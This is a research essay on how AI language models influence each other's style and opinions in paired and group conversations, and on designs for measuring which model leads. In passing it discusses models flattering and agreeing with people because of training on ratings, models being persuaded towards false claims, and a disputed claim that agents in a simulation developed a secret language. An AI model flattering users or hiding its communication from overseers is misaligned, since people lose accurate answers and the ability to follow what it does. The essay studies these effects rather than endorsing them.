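Sotala's post reproduces a conversation between Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2 that ends in "cosmic comedy". The two models influenced each other. Claude was the first to ask about their existence as language models, but it had already learned that its partner was a language model too from the opening message, which a person had written in Kimi's name. Claude also introduced the idea that the two were custodians of questions, and later the phrase "metaphysical comedy". Kimi introduced the images of melting snowflakes and of a universe that develops a sense of humour.

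Neither model clearly supplied more of the images. Sonnet 4 usually talks about consciousness when paired with a copy of itself, so it didn't need Kimi K2 to steer it there. The turn to comedy came mostly from Kimi, but we can't call it Kimi's habit without knowing how often two copies of Kimi end up joking about the cosmos.

Sotala did a more informative test with his Sonnet 4.5 run, twice regenerating the eighth message, which had proposed a story. Both times, the conversation again turned into joint storytelling.

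A reader suggested trying a different model to check whether the change of subject came from Anthropic's efforts to make Claude less flattering. Sotala kept the first seven messages and had Kimi K2 write the eighth. Kimi also wrote that it wanted to break the pattern, which Sotala took as a sign that the earlier conversation, not the model, caused the change.

The earlier messages support that reading. The second listed storytelling among several options, and the third contained a choice between "a world to build" and a constraint to play within. A model that proposed a world or a constraint in the eighth message was therefore taking up an earlier offer. Kimi's reply also took the image of trapdoors and the phrase "coupled system" from the seventh message.

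Kimi's behaviour with Sonnet 4 supports the same conclusion. That conversation ran much longer, and Kimi never tried to redirect it, so Kimi doesn't break every pattern it encounters. However, the two conversations had different partners and openings, and either could explain the difference.

A single model swap is still very little evidence. Even if Kimi changed the subject in only one in five such conversations, whatever their history, this trial could have been one of them. The swap also tried only one replacement for Sonnet 4.5, and that model may share its tendency. The test still needs its other half, which is to put Sonnet 4.5 into the middle of the conversation between Sonnet 4 and Kimi. If Sonnet 4.5 objected to the cosmic comedy where Kimi had carried on, that would suggest that the model matters as well as the history.

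Sotala also restarted the two Sonnet 4.5 instances from one step earlier, at the seventh message. They talked about themselves for longer, but eventually considered making something together. The earlier messages seem to have made a joint project likely without determining when it would begin.

### Who led after the swap?

Kimi and Sonnet 4.5 kept talking after the eighth message, and their conversation shows how a simple count can point to the wrong leader. Kimi set one rule after another, and Sonnet mostly obeyed. Sonnet answered five questions in one line each, changed one symbol in a line of Morse code and ended its sentences with words about seeing. Kimi then required palindromes (words that read the same in both directions) and finally messages made up only of palindromes.

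From then on, Sonnet supplied a new palindrome each time, 14 in all, and Kimi repeated 12 of them. Crediting each expression to the model that used it first in this part of the conversation would give Sonnet every point. But Kimi had invented the game, and eight of the 14 palindromes came from examples Kimi had listed. The count would need to include the messages before the loop to show that Kimi had set the form of the conversation.

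The final state also differs from the story and the dots that two copies of Sonnet 4.5 produced from the same seven messages. Kimi probably caused the difference, since it set the rules, but there was only one continuation of each kind, so it could also be due to chance.

In the same discussion, the reader who suggested the test mentioned a result from another user, niplav, in which two models ended up role-playing machine learning "because Kimi led". The comment gives only this conclusion. The result would be evidence of dominance only if Kimi also role-plays machine learning with a copy of itself and the other model doesn't.

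### Slang in groups of agents

Larger groups raise the same question about who influences whom. The company Emergence AI runs Emergence World, a simulation in which agents live together in towns for weeks, hold roles, vote and remember what has happened. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) built it partly to study how agents from different model families influence each other. Their first season had five worlds, one with a mixed population. The company ran each configuration several times, but the figures in its paper, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, come from one representative run.

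The second season, which the company reported in September 2026, attracted attention because agents had developed their own slang. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), 80 agents ran in eight worlds for 16 days. Seven worlds used a single model each, and the eighth mixed them. "Cold read", meaning a check by someone with no stake in the result, appeared 1,472 times in the mixed world. "The ledger remembers", a warning that past actions would count, appeared more than 5,000 times over the experiment.

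The Euronews headline *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) overstates the evidence. Baronchelli (2026) points out in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* that nobody has shown that the agents invented an entirely new language or deliberately hid what they were saying. The company also ran each of the eight worlds only once.

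The phrase counts can't show whether slang spreads less among different models. A single talkative agent could account for hundreds of uses, so the number of agents that adopted a phrase would be a better measure. Even if the mixed world had the least shared slang, this would be weak evidence, because it would have a one in eight chance of coming last if mixing made no difference.

Shared training is a further problem, because it may lead ten copies of one model to produce the same phrase without learning it from each other. If each copy has a 30 per cent chance of coming up with a phrase by itself, and no agent imitates another, then an average of three agents will use the phrase in a world of ten copies. In a mixed world with only one or two copies of that model, the average falls to 0.3 or 0.6. The phrase would seem to have spread five to ten times less in the mixed world, although it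 hadn't spread in either.

A later and much larger study, *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (Baronchelli, 2026), tracked how new names pass between agents in more than 2.5 million messages from eight simulated towns, 40 grid worlds and a public social network. Agents coined many names, but few became shared. Agents were more likely to adopt a name they had been exposed to, and adoption was highest near the agent that had coined it. We would expect this pattern if agents learn names from each other, although neighbours may also have similar things to name.

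In follow-up experiments, independent populations settled on different conventions, so a second run of the mixed world might produce different slang, and a different model might seem to lead. Results from pairs also may not carry over to groups. In his September essay, Baronchelli describes experiments in which groups of language models developed a bias that their members didn't have individually, and changing the group size could reverse a preference.

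The Emergence World data may nevertheless include a baseline for each model, which most backrooms transcripts lack. According to SmarterArticles, human reviewers couldn't follow about 55 per cent of the Gemini agents' messages in the first days, 50 per cent of the OpenAI agents' and 20 per cent of the DeepSeek agents', while Qwen and Mistral agents remained mostly easy to understand. If these figures come from the single-model worlds, a researcher could compare them with the same models' messages in the mixed world to see whether Qwen agents moved towards Gemini agents by becoming harder to understand, or Gemini agents moved towards Qwen agents by becoming clearer.

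## Why do some models pull harder than others?

No experiment has yet shown why one language model pulls harder than another in open conversation. Experiments have shown that models imitate the text they receive, that some are much easier to persuade than others, and that many write differently once they know which model they are addressing. Any of these might cause unequal pull, as might firm habits, remarks that call for a reply, or message length, but all of these explanations are still conjecture.

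### Imitating the conversation so far

Blevins and colleagues suggest that models match the style of a conversation because of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict whole documents. Most documents keep one style throughout, so continuing in the same style improves the model's predictions. They didn't test this hypothesis.

There is good evidence that models imitate their conversation partners. In 62.5 per cent of comparisons, the models in that study matched the length of the previous message more closely than the human speakers they replaced, and in 79.2 per cent they reused more of its words. Instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests, generally matched less than models that had only been pretrained. Larger models also matched slightly less, but the difference wasn't significant.

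Some of the apparent matching comes from a model's own habits rather than imitation. The largest pretrained Llama model rarely used quantifiers such as "some", whether or not the previous message contained one. Since most messages contained none, this looked like adaptation.

Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured adaptation in both directions, using real conversations between people and ChatGPT in eight languages. B's convergence towards A on a word or class of words is

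P(B uses it, given that A has just used it) − P(B uses it)

If a speaker uses a negation in 40 per cent of all replies, but in 60 per cent of replies to messages that contain one, the speaker's adaptation score is 0.2. In English, ChatGPT averaged 0.068 on function words and its users 0.035. On common nouns, ChatGPT scored 0.442 and its users 0.141. Across the eight languages, ChatGPT adapted about two to three times as much as its users on function words and three to four times as much on nouns. The users adapted to ChatGPT about as much as people adapt to each other.

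The gap in nouns may come partly from length. The English ChatGPT conversations contain about ten times as much text per turn as a collection of human technical-support chats, and a longer reply has more room to repeat a noun. It is less likely that the gap arises just because an answer to a question about dogs has to mention dogs, since the people asking for help in the support chats and the people giving it had almost identical scores, 0.104 and 0.103. The data cover only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models.

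If both partners in a conversation imitate this readily, they should end up sounding alike. Imitation alone doesn't make either one the leader, but it makes small differences between them matter more. In the linear model, accommodation weights of 0.20 and 0.25 give a dominance score of only 0.05, while weights of 0.90 and 0.95 give 0.34. Taken at face value, the pulls that Ko and Geiping measured for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano imply weights of almost exactly 0.90 and 0.95. Two very imitative models can therefore have a clear leader even when they imitate almost equally.

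Such a pair would also settle slowly. With these weights, one reply from each model removes only 14.5 per cent of the remaining distance to their final positions. After ten replies each, about a fifth of the original distance would be left, and the opening message could still affect which model seemed to lead.

A researcher could test whether imitation is a cause by pairing the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of one model with the same partners. If it is, the pretrained version should have the higher accommodation weight.

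### Firmer habits

A model with strong habits from training should move less than its partner. *When extremists win* (Navarro, Perfors and colleagues, 2018), a study of human learning, shows how large this effect can be. It simulates chains of learners. Each learner hears ten sentences from the previous one, estimates how often the language follows a certain grammatical rule, and produces ten sentences for the next.

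The learners begin with an expectation of how many sentences follow the rule, weighted as if they had already heard some sentences. One type expects 67 per cent, with a weight of only 3 sentences. The other expects 9 per cent, with a weight of 11 sentences.

| Learners | Rule-following in a chain of their own type | Rule-following in a mixed chain |
|---|---|---|
| Weak expectation | 67% | 36% |
| Strong expectation | 9% | 17.5% |
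| Both types together | – | 27% |

The average of the two expectations is 38 per cent, so the mixed chain ended well on the strong learners' side of it.

The linear model gives the same figures. A strong learner combines 11 imagined sentences with 10 real ones, so its accommodation weight is 10/21, or 0.48. A weak learner's is 10/13, or 0.77. If each learner is equally likely to follow either type, the equations give 36, 17.5 and 27 per cent. If the two types took turns, as in a conversation, they would settle at 30 and 19 per cent, and the strong learner would have a dominance score of 0.46.

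In another simulation, Navarro and colleagues found that when the learners passed on more information, they became more alike, but the strong ones dominated even more. The calculation above shows the same pattern. With 100 sentences per turn instead of 10, both weights rise above 0.9 and the dominance score rises to 0.56.

A firm learner can pull others without holding an extreme position. In another of their simulations, jurors vote one after another, and each can see the previous vote. "Goats" ignore it and vote for the plaintiff 40 per cent of the time. "Sheep" have a 60 per cent leaning towards the plaintiff but treat the previous vote as 90 per cent reliable. A long chain of sheep votes for the plaintiff 67 per cent of the time, more than any sheep's own leaning. In an equal mixture of sheep and goats, the figure falls to 43 per cent, close to the goats' own rate. The sheep resemble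 the amplifying model described earlier, which reached a striking state with a copy of itself but gave way to other partners.

But each learner in a chain takes one turn and never hears a reply, whereas a model in a conversation replies many times and can see everything both sides have written. A learner that kept adding up the evidence would give its starting expectation less weight with every message, so even a strong learner would gradually become easier to influence. Much of the evidence would also echo its own earlier messages.

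We don't know whether a language model's habits fade like this. In the ChatGPT data, Blevins found no consistent rise or fall in adaptation over up to ten exchanges. But Blevins measured adaptation by comparing each reply only with the message before it, which could miss a slow change.

*Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* points out that people learn a language from many others, while a learner in a chain hears only one. Small accidental patterns can then grow, because the next learner picks them up and exaggerates them. In this respect the chain resembles a pair of models more than it resembles human society, since two models in a loop also have only each other to learn from.

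Firmness doesn't explain much if the only evidence for it is that a model moved little. Claude Haiku had the lowest pull in the debates, but calling it firm just restates that result. A better test would vary the strength of a single habit. A researcher could put 3 examples of a writing style in a model's standing instructions, then 30 examples of the same style, and pair each version with the same partner. If strength matters, the version with 30 examples should move less, and its partner should move more.

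### Training to agree

Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of their answers. According to Ko and Geiping, researchers generally trace models' tendency to agree with and flatter people to this training. A model that has learned to agree might adopt its partner's opinions, and perhaps its style.

Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025), in *Persuade Me if You Can*, measured how far one model could shift another's opinions. One model tried to persuade a second to support a claim, and the second rated its own support from 1 to 5 as the conversation went on. The score is the share of the available distance that the second model moved. For example, a change from 2 to 4 covers two of the three available points and scores 0.67. The models took turns in both roles, on 961 matters of opinion and 817 false answers to factual questions.

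Each model's persuasiveness was fairly stable across these settings. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o were the most persuasive, about 30 per cent ahead of Claude 3 Haiku. How easily a model gave way depended much more on the setting, so a single accommodation weight per model couldn't describe it. On matters of opinion, GPT-4o was the most resistant model after one argument, but after several it gave way more than GPT-4o mini. Both were very resistant to false claims.

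A consistent opinion didn't protect a model from persuasion either. When Bozdag and colleagues asked each model for its initial rating several times, Llama 3.3 70B gave the most consistent answers, yet it was the easiest to persuade with a single argument.

*Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024) compared models on moral dilemmas and found that they differ far more in how easily they are persuaded than in how well they persuade. Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B were the easiest to persuade, and together changed their original decision in almost half of the scenarios. Persuasion mostly failed when the right choice was clearer. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade. By contrast, Cohen Priva and Sanker found that people in telephone conversations differed consistently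 only in how much they drew others towards their way of speaking.

The persuasion experiments also show how hard it can be to tell which model gave way. The second model's support for a false claim dropped sharply when the researchers reminded it of the claim and asked for its final opinion. Bozdag and colleagues give two explanations. The second model may have gone along with its partner out of politeness, without changing its opinion. Or the persuader may have been the one that gave way, drifting towards the second model's view during the conversation until the second model was agreeing with a position much like its own. Also rating the persuader's opinion after every turn would help to decide between these explanations.

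There is little evidence on whether models that are easy to persuade are also easy to move in style, because no experiment has measured both in the same conversations with enough models. Claude 3 Haiku was among the easiest to persuade and Claude Haiku moved least in the debates, but the debates used a later version, Haiku 4.5. Ko and Geiping's scores allow a rough comparison within one experiment. The agreement and assertiveness scores below come from self-play, and the models are listed in order of pull.

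| Model | Agreement | Assertiveness | Mean pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 0.363 | 0.346 | 0.266 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.622 | 0.518 | 0.357 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.812 | 0.278 | 0.442 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.194 | 0.661 | 0.517 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.696 | 0.297 | 0.540 |
| Nemotron | 0.877 | 0.745 | 0.588 |

More agreeable models tended to move further, with a rank correlation of 0.54, but six models are too few to rule out chance. Grok is the main exception. It agreed least and still moved more than half the distance, though its variable endpoints may have inflated its pull. Assertive models, which pressed their partners to accept a point, didn't seem any better at resisting their partners' style. Nemotron was the most assertive and moved furthest of the six.

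The imitation results also count against a simple version of this explanation. If assistant training made models easier to move in general, instruction-tuned models should match their partners' style more than pretrained ones do, but Blevins and colleagues generally found the reverse. Assistant training might still make models quicker to agree while making their style more fixed.

Bozdag and colleagues say their experiment can't explain why models differ, and suggest comparing open-source models whose training is fully known. To explain unequal pull, the most useful test would be to compare one model before and after training on human ratings, keeping its partners the same and measuring opinion and style separately.

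### Remarks that call for a reply in kind

Some messages limit what a sensible reply can be. A question calls for an answer, a goodbye calls for a goodbye, and a remark that the conversation has become repetitive is hard to answer without talking about the conversation. A model that often makes such remarks could determine what both models talk about, even if it is no better than its partner at resisting influence.

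Suppose that model A has a 10 per cent chance of starting a farewell on each turn, while model B never starts one. Once a farewell begins, both models continue it until the end. In a conversation of 20 turns, two copies of A end in farewells 88 per cent of the time and two copies of B never do. When A talks to B, only A's ten turns can start a farewell, so the conversation ends in one 65 per cent of the time. B has moved 74 per cent of the way to A's self-play result, and A has moved 26 per cent of the way to B's. A's dominance score is 0.48, even though both models respond to a farewell in the same way. A's lead would be smaller if the models could easily leave a farewell and return to their topic.

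Haiku made its partners talk more about the conversation itself and about ending it, which is consistent with this mechanism. When Haiku talks to itself, such remarks can also replace the argument. One debate about New Year's resolutions moved from qualified arguments to comments on the conversation, and Haiku said it needed "to gently interrupt this pattern".

Other results from the same experiment don't fit so well. Thanks and other social phrases also invite a reply in kind, and they made up 28.5 per cent of the argumentative content of GPT-4o mini's messages, the highest share of any model in the comparison. If the invitation were enough, GPT-4o mini's partners should have used more of these phrases than in self-play, but their average fell very slightly, by 0.013. Praise did spread from GPT-4o mini to its partners, so it may matter whether a phrase is directed at the partner personally.

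A researcher could test this explanation by deleting Haiku's questions and remarks about the conversation before passing its messages on, then adding similar remarks to GPT-4o mini's messages in a second set of runs. If the remarks cause the pull, Haiku should lose much of its lead in the first set and GPT-4o mini should gain influence in the second. The researcher would also need a control set with some ordinary sentences deleted instead, because shorter messages might themselves have less influence.

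### Length and formatting

If A writes 400 words per message and B writes 100, A writes four-fifths of the text both models see. Suppose each model has a susceptibility of 0.8 and divides it between the two sides' last messages in proportion to their length. B then gives four-fifths of its susceptibility to A's message, and A gives one-fifth to B's. The earlier formula for the accommodation weight gives 0.44 for A and 0.76 for B. A's dominance score is 0.48, so length alone would give A a large lead over an equally susceptible model.

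Nobody has shown that a model's susceptibility follows length in this way. Length could be a result of influence as well as a cause, since models tend to match the length of the messages they receive. If B starts to write as much as A, A's advantage shrinks. Blevins and colleagues limited replies to 40 tokens, so their experiment can't show whether a model would match a partner that writes several hundred words.

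Headings, lists and bold type could have a similar effect by making one model's habits easier to copy. Haiku fits this idea, since its partners adopted its boldface, but Nemotron doesn't. In one self-play debate about violent video games, Nemotron began using emphatic formatting and repeating slogans word for word, but in mixed debates it moved further towards its partners than any of the other five models in the table above.

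Ko and Geiping's formula for pull has no term for message length, so a model could lead in their results simply because it writes more. A direct test would run each pair four times, once with both models writing short messages, once with both writing long ones, and once with each model writing long messages while the other writes short ones. If length matters, the lead should move towards whichever model writes more. Repeating the four runs with all formatting removed before each message reaches the partner would show how much the formatting adds.

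### Recognising the partner

A model might also behave differently because it recognises which model it is talking to. In *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2025) tested recognition by showing models a single answer and asking which model family had written it. The answers came from nine models in five families and included maths solutions, code, summaries, and opinions on political and moral questions.

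Models identified their own family best, often with more than 90 per cent accuracy, but this may exaggerate their ability. On maths answers, GPT models had an F1 score of 0.37 for identifying their own family. F1 combines the share of GPT answers that a model finds with the share of its "GPT" guesses that are right. If the nine models contributed equally, a model that always guessed "GPT" would score 0.36. At least for maths, the apparent self-recognition could be little more than a tendency for models to name their own family.

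Models were poor at identifying which family another model belonged to. Their accuracy averaged 33.8 per cent for models released before the identifying model's training data ended, and 14.9 per cent for newer ones. Random guessing among five families would give 20 per cent. Most of these tests used only one message, and a long conversation would contain more clues. Models with stronger reasoning were somewhat better at identifying other families.

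A model writes differently when it knows which model its partner is. Choi and colleagues had one model explain maths problems to another, telling it either the other model's name or only that it was "another agent". Weaker models solved up to 10 per cent more problems when the explaining model knew their names, apparently because it gave them more structured explanations. In a second experiment, most models won more comparisons when they knew which model would judge their answers. The researchers changed only what the model knew about its partner, so this is good evidence that the knowledge caused the improvement. But they measured success at tasks, not whether either model moved towards the other's style.

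Adapting to a partner may not count as pull. A model that gives a weaker partner numbered steps has changed its style because of that partner, but the partner may not write in numbered steps itself. Ko and Geiping's measures would record much of such a change as off-axis drift. A model that is good at recognising its partners could also appear to pull less, because it adjusts to each of them while they continue as usual.

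Recognition could also affect the self-play baseline. If a model writes more freely when it identifies its partner as a copy of itself, its self-play endpoint partly reflects that recognition. Its change of style with a different model would then look like the new partner's influence, even if that partner's messages had no effect.

Researchers could use false labels to test whether a model is moved by its partner's messages or by its beliefs about who its partner is. They could pair Claude with GPT and with another Claude, and in each case tell it that its partner is GPT, that its partner is Claude, or nothing about its partner. If Claude's endpoint follows the label regardless of which model is writing, its beliefs about its partner are causing the movement. If the endpoint follows the actual partner regardless of the label, the partner's messages are causing it.

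## What can make the test name the wrong partner, and what design would prevent it?

A model can look dominant because it spoke first, had the stronger role or wrote more, even if its partner is just as hard to influence. Chance can also make the less variable model look dominant, as the calculation of noise in the pull score showed. A researcher can detect most of these errors in the data and remove them by running the conversations in more combinations.

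### Speaking order and roles

In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) ran debates about multiple-choice questions between one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one. Each agent spoke once per round for four rounds. The researchers also had each model answer alone, and they measured influence on the questions where the two sides' solo answers differed and the debate adopted one of them. Across ten combinations of models, the stronger model had much less influence when it spoke last than when it spoke first. A researcher who used only one order could have mistaken the effect of speaking order for a difference between the models.

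The effect of speaking order may fade in longer conversations. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested all six speaking orders of a neutral, a Republican and a Democratic agent. It reports that early attitudes leaned right when the Republican spoke first and left when the Democrat did. By the closing remarks, attitudes were usually the same whether an opinionated or a neutral agent had spoken first.

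If the apparent leader changes when the other model speaks first, speaking order explains at least part of the lead. Averaging over equal numbers of runs in each order removes this effect, as averaging over the two roles did in the backrooms example.

Roles can have an even larger effect. Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026) ran 1,049 negotiations among 15 agents for *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*. In each, a requester tried to raise money from a holder, which had $100 and was told to keep as much as it could. Holders won 83 per cent of the games. If each pair had played only once, whichever model held the money would probably have looked dominant. Every agent therefore played both roles against every other.

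In a debate, the researcher has to vary the sides and the speaking order separately. If A always opens when it supports the proposal, nobody can tell an advantage of opening from an advantage of supporting. Varying both separately takes four versions of each debate. Conversations without roles need only two versions and are closer to the open conversations this test is meant to explain.

### Length, instructions and format

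A model that writes much more than its partner may lead for that reason alone. One sign of this is that its lead is larger in runs where it writes a larger share of the words. To keep the lengths similar, the experimenter can ask both models for about 150 words and request a new reply whenever one is much shorter or longer. This is better than a low token limit, which would equalise the lengths but cut sentences off.

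A system prompt can favour one model by calling for something that model does anyway. Suppose under a plain prompt A writes verse in self-play (0 on the earlier scale) and B writes checklists (10). Adding an invitation to be poetic moves B's self-play endpoint to 6 and leaves A's at 0. If the two then talk under this prompt without influencing each other, they end at 0 and 6. Compared with the plain self-play runs, B seems to have moved 40% of the way to A.

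Measuring B's baseline in self-play under the same poetic prompt corrects this error, because the baseline becomes 6 and B's movement becomes zero. The prompt might still make B easier to influence, so the researcher should repeat the test with a prompt closer to B's habits. If A leads under both prompts, the wording probably isn't the cause.

A less obvious problem is the chat format. Each model's history labels its partner as the user, and some models may defer to users more than others do. A deferential model would then look weaker than it would in a conversation between equals. If a model keeps offering help or asking what its partner would like next, it is probably treating its partner as a user to be served.

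To check whether the chat format affects which model leads, the researcher can write the conversation out as a script with two named speakers, put the whole script in one message and ask the model for the next speech. If a different model leads this way, the format was partly responsible for the original result. It is also worth telling both models, in the same words, that their partner is another AI system, but this doesn't remove the user label.

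### Turns, versions and partners

Stopping too early can make the first speaker seem dominant even when both models have equal weights. Ko and Geiping found that their debates kept drifting from the original topic over the 20 turns. They also gave Claude Opus only 10 turns of self-play because of their budget, so its endpoint isn't strictly comparable with the other models'. Calculating dominance after 20, 30 and 40 messages is a simple check. If the score is still changing, the conversations are too short.

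A company can also update a model without changing its name. If a researcher runs self-play in March and mixed-play in May, the effect of an April update will look like the partner's influence. Further training can change a model's behaviour a lot. Sadab and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on dialogues in which the assistant was always the persuader. After that training, the model gave away 84 per cent of its money as a holder, up from 12 per cent, with the same prompts and opponents.

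The researcher should therefore use dated model versions where the company offers them, and run self-play and mixed-play in random order over the same days. Repeating some self-play conversations at the end will show whether a model has changed. The researcher should also report exact model names. Ko and Geiping's list of models includes both Qwen 3.5 Flash and Qwen 3.5 9B, but their results say only "Qwen 3.5", so the two results for Grok and Qwen might come from different Qwen models.

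The remaining error is to treat one partner as typical of all, as the paper does in its conclusions about GPT-4.1 nano. *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (2026) guards against this by testing each of four methods with a Qwen partner, a Llama partner and a partner that uses that same method.

An average over several models can depend on one of them. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that payoff size affected cooperation on average across five models. The average effect was no longer significant without Grok 4.20, although each of the other four models still responded to payoff size. A researcher can detect this dependence by leaving out each model in turn and recalculating the result.

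### A complete set of pairings

These controls fit into one design. Each of six models talks to itself and to every other model, with no assigned roles. The conversations start from ten openings that differ in tone, and every mixed pair uses both speaking orders. The researcher runs each combination five times and puts the results in a table with a row for each speaker and a column for each partner.

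Psychologists use the social relations model to analyse tables like this. David Kenny and Larry La Voie developed it in the late 1970s, according to Kenny (2021), and published it in 1984. It divides each score into five parts:

score = grand mean + speaker's own tendency + what the partner elicits + pair-specific part + noise

*Social Relations Model* (Locke, 2016) explains the parts with an example about trust. If A trusts B, A may be a trusting person, B may be someone everyone trusts, or A may trust B in particular.

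Suppose that the score is the share of a model's messages that comments on the conversation itself. The grand mean is 0.20. The speaker effects for models A to D are +0.10, 0, −0.04 and −0.06, and the partner effects are +0.12, −0.02, −0.04 and −0.06. Without noise or pair-specific parts, B's score with A is 0.20 + 0 + 0.12, or 0.32. The other scores follow in the same way:

| Speaker | With A | With B | With C | With D | Row mean |
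|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.260 |
| B | 0.32 | – | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.207 |
| C | 0.28 | 0.14 | – | 0.10 | 0.173 |
| D | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.10 | – | 0.160 |
| Column mean | 0.287 | 0.180 | 0.173 | 0.160 | 0.200 |

A researcher who sees only the scores has to work back to the effects. Subtracting the grand mean from A's row mean gives 0.06, which is too low. A elicits more of these comments than any other partner does, and it is the only model that never has A as a partner. With n models, the correct formula is:

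speaker effect = (n−1)² / (n(n−2)) × row mean + (n−1) / (n(n−2)) × column mean − (n−1) / (n−2) × grand mean

For A this is 9/8 × 0.260 + 3/8 × 0.287 − 3/2 × 0.200, or 0.10. Swapping the row and column means gives A's partner effect, 0.12. The formula also reproduces the estimates for Kenny's six-person example in *Mathematics of the SRM*.

The same example shows why a small group exaggerates differences between speakers. When each person has only a few partners, the effects specific to each pair don't average out. The estimated speaker effects have a variance of 1.77 with six people and 2.11 with four, but Kenny's corrected variance is 1.31 in both cases.

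Repeated runs separate the pair-specific part of a score from noise. A score of 0.40 for A with B in one conversation, instead of 0.28, could be chance, but if A also averages 0.40 with B over many runs, something about the pair is probably responsible. *The Social Relations Model* (Back and Kenny, 2010) puts the minimum at two observations per pair.

The method needs a group of at least four, according to Kenny's *Social Relations Modeling Information* (1998), and can handle only a few missing cells. In the simulations in Schönbrodt, Back and Schmukle's *TripleR*, estimates for a group of seven were fairly reliable with up to six cells missing. Ko and Geiping's data on seven models are missing ten, all involving GPT-4.1 nano, so analysing the other six models alone would be safer.

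### What to do with self-play

The researcher leaves the self-play cells out of the calculation, then compares their actual scores with the scores it predicts. If A's copy acted like any other partner, A would score 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.12 = 0.42 in self-play. If A scores 0.55 instead, the extra 0.13 comes from pairing two copies, perhaps because they amplify each other or because A recognises its own style.

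Psychologists adjust people's ratings of themselves in a similar way. *RR*, the manual page for a function in the TripleR software, describes subtracting the person's two effects and the average self-rating from each self-rating. Applied to the models, this method gives 0.10 for A if the other three score exactly as predicted in self-play. Subtracting the self-play average keeps an increase that all models share when they talk to themselves from being counted as specific to A.

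A large partner effect doesn't by itself show dominance. If self-play matched the predictions, A would score 0.42 with a copy of itself and B would score 0.18 with its own copy. When they talk to each other, A falls to 0.28 and B rises to 0.32, so each moves by 0.14. As long as the formula also fits self-play and there is no pair-specific part, both movements always equal the difference between the partner effects, so the formula can't represent one model moving more than the other.

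To study dominance, the researcher should apply the statistical model to the pull scores instead. The speaker effect then shows how easily a language model moves, and the partner effect shows how strongly it draws others. Self-play cells stay empty because there is no line between a language model's endpoint and itself. If the table's numbers were pulls, B would move 0.32 towards A, and A would move 0.28 towards B. A's dominance score would be only 0.04, because A draws others most strongly but also moves most easily. A language model can also draw others weakly and move little itself, and *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026) warns that low influence on others doesn't by itself identify a follower.

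When Sadab and colleagues used this method on their negotiations, the holder's identity explained 47 per cent of the variation in how much money changed hands, the requester's identity 2 per cent and the particular match-up 3 per cent. Part of the gap between holder and requester came from a few extreme agents. When the researchers left out the three holders that never lost and two agents they had trained to persuade, the holder explained 22 per cent and the requester 4 per cent, so the holder still mattered more, but by a factor of about five instead of 25.

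### Holding one partner fixed

A full set of pairings shows how far each model moved, but each movement depends on both partners. A researcher can isolate one model by giving it a fixed partner, whose messages are recorded beforehand and can't respond. If these messages stay at position c, a model with resting point h and accommodation weight w settles at:

x = (1 − w)h + wc

A's weight is (x − h) / (c − h). If A rests at h = 0 and settles at x = 3 with a partner held at c = 10, its weight is 0.3.

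Holding the partner at two different fixed positions is better still. If the same model settles at 3 with a partner held at 10 and at 1.2 with a partner held at 4, then the weight is w = (3 − 1.2) / (10 − 4), which is again 0.3. The resting point cancels out, so the result doesn't depend on self-play, where two copies can create the endpoint by influencing each other. A third position would test whether the weight is the same at every distance.

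The weight can also be negative. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) fits a similar weight to agents that choose locations in pairs. A value of 0 means the agent ignores its partner, 1 means it aligns fully, and a negative value means it moves away.

A drawback of recorded messages is that they don't respond to what the model has just written. If A asks a question and the next message ignores it, A may comment on that, and the researcher could mistake the comment for A's usual interest in the conversation itself. A partner that leads by asking well-judged questions also loses its influence, and two models can no longer build on each other's images.

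The recordings will fit better if they come from the partner's earlier conversations with another model, with the same opening and in the same order. The researcher can then compare the results with those from live conversations. With weights of 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, the linear model predicts that A will move 0.05 of the distance between their endpoints and B will move 0.76. If B moves much further than 0.76 when A can reply, A's replies probably add to A's pull.

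### Swapping a model partway through

Once a conversation has settled into a pattern, its history may keep that pattern going whichever models continue it. A model swap tests this by replacing one model with another while keeping the history. Sotala swapped Kimi K2 into a Sonnet 4.5 conversation, but only in that direction and at one point. A fuller test would swap each model into the other's self-play, once early and once late, and let every conversation run for another 40 messages.

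The earlier example in which A dominates B shows why both directions matter. A rests at 0 and B at 10, and together they settle at 0.48 and 2.38. In the linear model, the final positions don't depend on the starting point, so every swap should lead to these same positions.

| Late swap | If only the models matter | If the history holds them |
|---|---|---|
| B joins A's self-play | A at 0.48, B at 2.38 | Both near 0 |
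| A joins B's self-play | A at 0.48, B at 2.38 | Both near 10 |

The two predictions are close together when B joins A's verse conversation, so ordinary variation could hide the difference, but they are far apart when A joins B's checklist conversation. A researcher who tried only the first swap might credit A with a result that the conversation's history had caused.

Swapping models early as well as late shows how much history is needed to keep a conversation on its course. If model A, swapped into B's conversation, turns it to verse after six messages but not after 30, both the model and the history matter. The researcher should also let the original models continue several times from the same point to measure how much the outcome varies without a swap.

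### What the experiment would cost

Suppose each conversation has 40 messages, 20 from each side. Self-play needs only one order, because swapping two identical copies changes nothing. The researcher can add fixed partners for all six models and swaps for the three pairs whose results are hardest to interpret.

| Part | Calculation | Conversations | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-play | 15 pairs × 2 orders × 10 openings × 5 runs | 1,500 | 60,000 |
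| Self-play | 6 models × 10 openings × 5 runs | 300 | 12,000 |
| Fixed partner | 6 models × 2 positions × 10 openings × 5 runs | 600 | 12,000 |
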